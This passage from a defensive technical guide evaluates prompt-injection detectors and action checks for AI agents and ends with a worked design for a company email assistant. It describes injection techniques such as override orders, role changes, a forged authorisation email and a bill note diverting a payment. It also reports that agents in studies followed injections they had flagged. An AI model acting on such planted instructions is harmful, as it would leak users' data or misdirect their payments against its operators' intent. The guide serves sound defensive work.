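| --- | --- | --- |
| User asks the agent to send the report as the document directs | harmless | attack |
| User asks the agent to tidy up the drafts as the document directs | attack | harmless |

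Every text and every request appears once with each label, so only a detector that compares the text with the request can have an AUROC above 0.5. Some sets should also contain attacks that stay on the user's topic, such as an instruction to send the report to an extra recipient, because otherwise a detector could succeed just by matching topics.

With such texts, a team can test the value of the request in six steps:

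1. Run the same detector on the same texts with the true request, with no request and with an unrelated one. If the detector needs training, train a separate version without requests.
2. Run a judge with at least two differently worded questions, one limited to actions and one that also covers answers and false claims.
3. Add harmless outputs from the team's own agent, each with the request that produced it. Include outputs with useful instructions, like the grammar checker's advice.
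4. Set the threshold separately for each version, on one batch of harmless outputs, so that all versions have the same false-alarm rate. Context can shift every score, as it did for Sheltron, so a shared threshold would be misleading.
5. On a second batch, compare the TPR at that false-alarm rate, text by text and separately for each kind of attack. A higher AUROC alone is not a reason to add the request.
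6. Count how many of the agent's harmless tasks each version would interrupt, and how many of the attacks it misses actually work on the agent.

If including the user's request helps the detector only on the crossed texts, the team should check how often its agent encounters such texts. An agent that only summarises documents may rarely read an instruction that it ought to follow, so a text-only detector could do almost as well. An agent that carries out instructions from tickets or shared documents reads them all the time, so the request is much more likely to be worth including.

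## Deciding what a detector can be relied on for

A detector that depends on trigger words is still useful if most injections that reach an agent contain them. Researchers have collected injections from real websites to find out whether most do.

### Injections planted on real websites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The addresses came from about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched these pages, and the server responses that delivered them, for 3,963 phrases typical of known attacks. They took the phrases from earlier research, industry reports and public demonstrations, and added variants by swapping in synonyms. Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, supplied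 another 3,346 matches.

Many matches were tutorials or articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers read the text surrounding the matches and confirmed 15,387 of 31,206 as injections. Common Crawl accounts for 12,075 of these injections, on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

Of the confirmed injections, 99% are meant to replace the model's task outright. The ten most widespread templates, which make up 73% of the collection, all contain an order to disregard earlier instructions. Site operators planted 78% of the injections, often to keep AI scrapers away, expose bots or spoil their output. Only 13 injections are meant to extract data. When thirteen models summarised pages containing a sample of 100 injections, in four page formats, they followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%).

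The 99% figure is weak evidence of how common override wording is among all injections, because the search could find only those that contained one of its phrases. If the same pages also held 15,000 injections written as polite requests or false statements, the search would have missed almost all of them. The reported share would still be 99%, although the true share would be about half.

Khodayari and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They call their count a lower bound and write that the search may miss implicit, disguised and non-English injections. But they conclude that attackers replace instructions directly instead of using subtle persuasion, and their data can't show that.

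Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to manipulate search results and other simple injections. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This scan also began by searching for well-known phrases, and Google says it might miss uncommon ones. Google's Gemini model and human reviewers then sorted the matches. Since both searches could miss injections that don't use well-known phrases, their agreement doesn't show that other kinds of injection are rare.

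The data support using phrase filters as a first layer. In Common Crawl, 20,350 pages contained a match, and nearly half of those (9,676) contained a confirmed injection. The other 10,674 were false alarms, about one per 112,000 pages. The tests of trained detectors described earlier were too small to establish a false-alarm rate that low. The rate is probably low because the phrases are longer and more specific than single trigger words such as "ignore". Such a filter takes almost no compute to run, but nobody knows what share of all injections it catches.

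### Injections that reached a browser agent

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with about 603,000 pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that its own language-model classifier had flagged. They added pages that matched any of 25 text patterns. Three frontier models then voted twice on each page. The researchers kept the 58,036 pages, out of roughly 1.09 million distinct ones, that received at least four of the six votes.

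After further checks, 32,187 of these remained. Another 6,488 came from an older benchmark, for a total of 38,675. The researchers kept the wording of each injection, rewrote the page around it to remove private information, and made a clean copy of the same page. A detector therefore can't score well by recognising the topics or layouts of attacked pages.

A classifier can find injections that contain none of the phrases on a list. This collection looks very different from the web scan, with only 10.8% of the attacked pages classed as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Attempts to change the model's role make up 25.0%, multi-step chains 22.2%, and lures based on available tools 13.4%. Each page has only one class, so some injections in the other classes probably contain override wording too.

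Chen and colleagues label 95.9% of the injections in this collection as explicit in style, 3.1% as indirect and 1.0% as stealthy. The most common injection here therefore seems to be an explicit instruction that doesn't rely mainly on telling the model to ignore something. A team with limited time should test its detector on instructions of this kind first.

The low share of indirect injections is less reliable. The voting models checked for an instruction that tries to redirect the agent, so they would mostly have excluded false statements without an instruction. The agent's classifier may also have missed unusual injections before the voting.

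### Good at spotting injections, but not at ignoring them

Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models as detectors on 9,175 pairs. The models got a fixed prompt and a page, but not the user's request. Among the prompted models, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. It falsely flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of clean pages, depending on the page format.

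The table gives results for pages converted to Markdown, a simple text format. The shares of attacks caught are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 77% | 3.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, main threshold | 94% | 7.4% |
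| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 84% | 0.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on the benchmark's other pairs. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models. Its training and test pages come from the same collection, so it would probably do worse on emails. The comparison also favours GPT-5.5, one of the three models that selected the injections.

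Fifteen of the models also worked as agents on the attacked pages. They followed the injection in 11,035 cases, and in 74.15% of those the same model had flagged the page in the separate detection test. By a rough calculation, these models flagged close to 80% of all the attacked pages. The two shares are nearly the same, which suggests that recognising an injection did little to stop a model from following it. The comparison is loose because some models contributed many more cases than others. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.59%.

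"Following" here includes adopting a tone or repeating a link that only the injection asked for, and the agents had instructions not to pause for confirmation, so many of these cases may have done no harm. Still, an operator shouldn't assume that an agent is safe because its model is good at spotting injections. A separate detection call before the agent read the page would have caught about three quarters of the injections that agents went on to follow. But for most of these models, the false-alarm rates in the table are so high that few operators could block every page the model flags.

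### OpenAI's case for limiting the damage

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) covers the most effective attacks, which may not be the most common. In OpenAI's experience, these attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, where an attacker manipulates someone with a plausible story. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email follows up on a company restructuring, lists some routine tasks, and claims that the assistant has full authorisation to process employee data. When OpenAI tested the email with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

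This is compatible with the web scans, because crude injections can be the most common kind and still succeed less often than an email written for its target. But OpenAI gives no count of such attacks, and its example came from security researchers, so the post shows that they can work but not how often criminals try them. The example also openly mentions the assistant's role, so a good detector might catch it.

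According to OpenAI, detectors usually miss fully developed attacks because catching them is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The two identical refund emails are an extreme example of this missing context.

OpenAI therefore also limits what a successful attack can do. It compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The company expects that some customers will lie to the worker, so its software caps the refunds. An engineer can look for the equivalent limits in an agent with source-sink analysis:

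1. List the sources, the places where an outsider can put text that the agent reads.
2. List the sinks, the actions that could do harm in the wrong context, such as sending data to a third party.
3. Find the paths by which text from a source can influence a sink.
4. Put a control on the sink that works even if the agent has believed the text.

OpenAI's Safe Url is a control of this kind for web addresses. If an injection gets an agent to open an address that contains a private detail and points to the attacker's server, the server records the detail, and the user may never notice.

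The check described in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) uses an index of public addresses, built by a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations. If the exact address is in the index, it existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's data, so the agent may open it. Otherwise the system directs the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the link. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to catalogue their sites, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites, according to OpenAI's help page.

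OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites instead, but a trusted site can redirect the agent to a different site. A strict list would also cause frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking.

The wording of the injection makes no difference to this check. A command, a story and a false statement all fail in the same way if they lead to a web address that isn't in the index. But the check covers only data that leaves through a web address, so it doesn't stop the agent from giving a false summary or emailing a document to the wrong person. The two posts don't report how often the warning appears or how often users choose to continue, so we can't tell how much protection the confirmation adds.

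### Checking the decision before the agent acts

Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, apply a check to every action that changes something, such as a payment or a sent message. In one of their examples, the user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and an attacker has added a note to the bill asking for the same amount to go to a second account as a service charge. A rule that only allows payment tools would let this through, because the real task needs the same tool. ARGUS works in five steps:

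1. It derives limits on the task from the user's request, such as its type and scope.
2. Whenever the agent reads something, a language model splits the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A passage is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing the agent read earlier supports.
3. When the agent proposes an action, ARGUS traces each detail, such as the payee and the amount, back to the passages it came from.
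4. If a detail rests on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages would support it on their own.
5. ARGUS also checks that the whole action stays within the limits from the first step. It then lets the action go ahead, or blocks it and gives the agent a hint for another attempt.

Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on 40 tasks that an agent can complete only by using what it reads. They attacked each task in eight ways, for a total of 320 attacks.

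| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks with a blocked action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | none |
| Telling the agent to treat outside text as data | 33.1% | 90.0% | none |
| PIGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| ToolFilter, which limits the agent to tools the request calls for | 8.8% | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| MELON, which compares runs with and without the request | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
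| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% |

ARGUS let 12 attacks succeed, compared with 41 for PIGuard and 92 with no defence, and it used 1.24 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 92.5% to 87.5%, but this is a difference of only two tasks out of 40, which is too small to measure the loss reliably.

ARGUS was much better at stopping the attacker's action than at making sure the agent completed the user's task. Under attack, the agent completed the task 34.1% of the time with ARGUS and 38.4% without it. Blocking a fraudulent payment is much better than letting it through, but in most of these cases the user still didn't get what they had asked for.

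The method still depends on judging text. When Weng and colleagues removed the labelling in the second step and treated everything the agent read as benign, 25.0% of attacks succeeded, nearly as many as with no defence. If a forged bill just gives the wrong amount, the labelling model may label it benign, and ARGUS would then trace the amount to that passage and approve the payment.

When the attackers knew exactly how ARGUS worked and rewrote their text to get around it, their overall success rate rose only to 5.9%. For misleading instructions passed from one agent to another, it rose from 2.5% to 15.0%. The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, for both the agent and the checks, and a current model might do better at both.

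### The objection to treating outside text only as data

A stricter policy would let the agent read outside text but never act on anything in it. Weng and colleagues object that this blocks legitimate work. For example, the agent couldn't help a user who asks it to do what Alice requested in her email.

Their results support the objection only for defences that enforce such a separation. Telling the agent to treat outside text as data had almost no effect on harmless tasks, but it didn't reduce attacks either. MELON enforces something close to this separation by running the agent a second time with the user's request hidden and treating an action that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. When Alice's email legitimately determines the action, the same action can appear in both runs, which probably explains why MELON blocked actions in 14 of the 40 harmless tasks.

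The size of this loss depends on how often users delegate decisions to what the agent reads. Weng and colleagues wrote all 40 of their tasks to require such delegation. An assistant that mainly summarises and searches would lose far less, and its operator could forbid outside text from causing actions. An operator can also apply that rule to only some actions. For example, an email from Alice might be allowed to determine the time of a meeting but never the recipient of a payment.

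### A worked decision for an email assistant

Suppose a company has 500 employees and an assistant that reads 100,000 emails a week. The assistant summarises and files them and drafts replies. It can also send, forward and delete email, open links and start payments. It takes 5,000 actions a week, ten per employee. These numbers are invented, as are the costs below unless we cite a source.

**A cheap detector on every email** should stop injections that are recognizable from their text: override wording, known templates, and explicit orders to the assistant, including polite ones. A phrase filter can handle the first two, and a small trained detector can handle the third. At BrowseSafe-Guard's price, screening every email would cost $18 a week, compared with $1,895 to $18,061 for the frontier models at their web-page prices, though emails are usually shorter than web pages.

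False alarms matter more than the price. A 0.1% false-alarm rate means 100 wrongly flagged emails a week, or one per employee every five weeks. At GPT-6 Astra's 15.1%, the assistant would wrongly skip about 15,000 emails a week. The company should set the detector's threshold using its own harmless mail and accept the detection rate that results.

The detector should check both the original email and the text that the agent reads. About 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to people, because the text was in places that browsers don't display, or was tiny or the same colour as the background. Converting an email to plain text removes these signs that text was hidden. The models in their trials followed 3.9% of injections in plain text and 1.1% in HTML. Hidden text alone shouldn't be enough to block an email, though, because ordinary newsletters often contain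 some.

When the detector flags an email, the assistant should skip it, leave it in the inbox and warn the user, because the email may target the user as well. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

**A task-aware check on some actions.** A check that compares the proposed action with the user's request and its evidence, as ARGUS does, is worth running when

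p · r · L > c + f · d.

Here p is the chance that an injection caused the action, r is the share of such actions that the check stops, and L is the loss if one goes through. The cost of running the check is c, the chance that it blocks a legitimate action is f, and the loss from that interruption is d.

The ARGUS results suggest r = 0.87 and f = 0.075, though ARGUS counts false blocks per task, not per action. Suppose p is 1 in 5,000, the check costs 2 cents and an interruption costs $5 of an employee's time. Each check then costs about 40 cents on average, including false interruptions, and pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $2,300. It would be worth running before the assistant forwards a contract, but not before it archives a newsletter. If p is only 1 in 100,000, the break-even loss rises to about $45,000.

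Interruptions account for 37.5 of the 40 cents, so a check with fewer false blocks would save more than a cheaper model. The company will have to guess p at first, since no published study measures it for an inbox. The company can then run the check silently for a few weeks and have someone review the actions it would have blocked. This review gives only a lower limit for p, because it doesn't include attacks that the check missed.

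A short list of actions need a person's approval even if the detector has passed every email involved. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The detector reduced the success rate of the original injections from 4.00% to 1.37%. When attackers could revise each injection up to 64 times, they succeeded on 84.18% of tasks with the detector and 93.55% without it. A determined attacker can send many emails, so the agent shouldn't do anything the company can't undo just because the detector passed an email.

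| What the assistant does | Cheap detector | Task-aware check | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarises or answers a question | yes | no | no |
| Labels or archives an email | yes | no | no, but the user can undo it |
| Drafts a reply | yes | no | the user reads and sends it |
| Replies within the company without an attachment | yes | if the content is sensitive | no |
| Opens a link | yes | no | if the exact address isn't known to be public |
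| Sends data or files to a new or outside recipient | yes | yes | always |
| Deletes permanently or changes forwarding rules or access rights | yes | yes | always |
| Makes a payment or changes bank details | yes | yes | always, with a check of the finance records |

Ordinary software should trigger the confirmation and display the actual recipient, sum and attachments. If the assistant wrote the confirmation message, an injection that had misled it could also mislead the user. For payments, an accurate display isn't enough. An employee can't tell from it whether an approval is genuine, so the finance system has to confirm that.

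The list of actions that need approval must stay short, for the reason OpenAI gives about warnings. If one action in ten needs approval, each employee sees about one request a week and has time to read it, instead of the ten a week, most of them trivial, that would come if every action needed approval.

None of these layers reliably stops the assistant from passing on a false statement when it only summarises an email. The assistant can at least say who made each claim, so that "the supplier's email gives a new account number" doesn't become "the supplier has a new account number". If an employee then makes the payment by hand, it needs the same finance check as a payment made by the assistant.

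The company will need to retest the detector regularly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes indirect injection as a problem that can't be solved once and for all. In the BrowseSafe++ collection, attempts to change the model's role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. A detector chosen using 2025 examples could become less effective without any change to its software. The company should add recent injections to its test set every few months, and shouldn't shorten the confirmation list just because the detector scores well on them.
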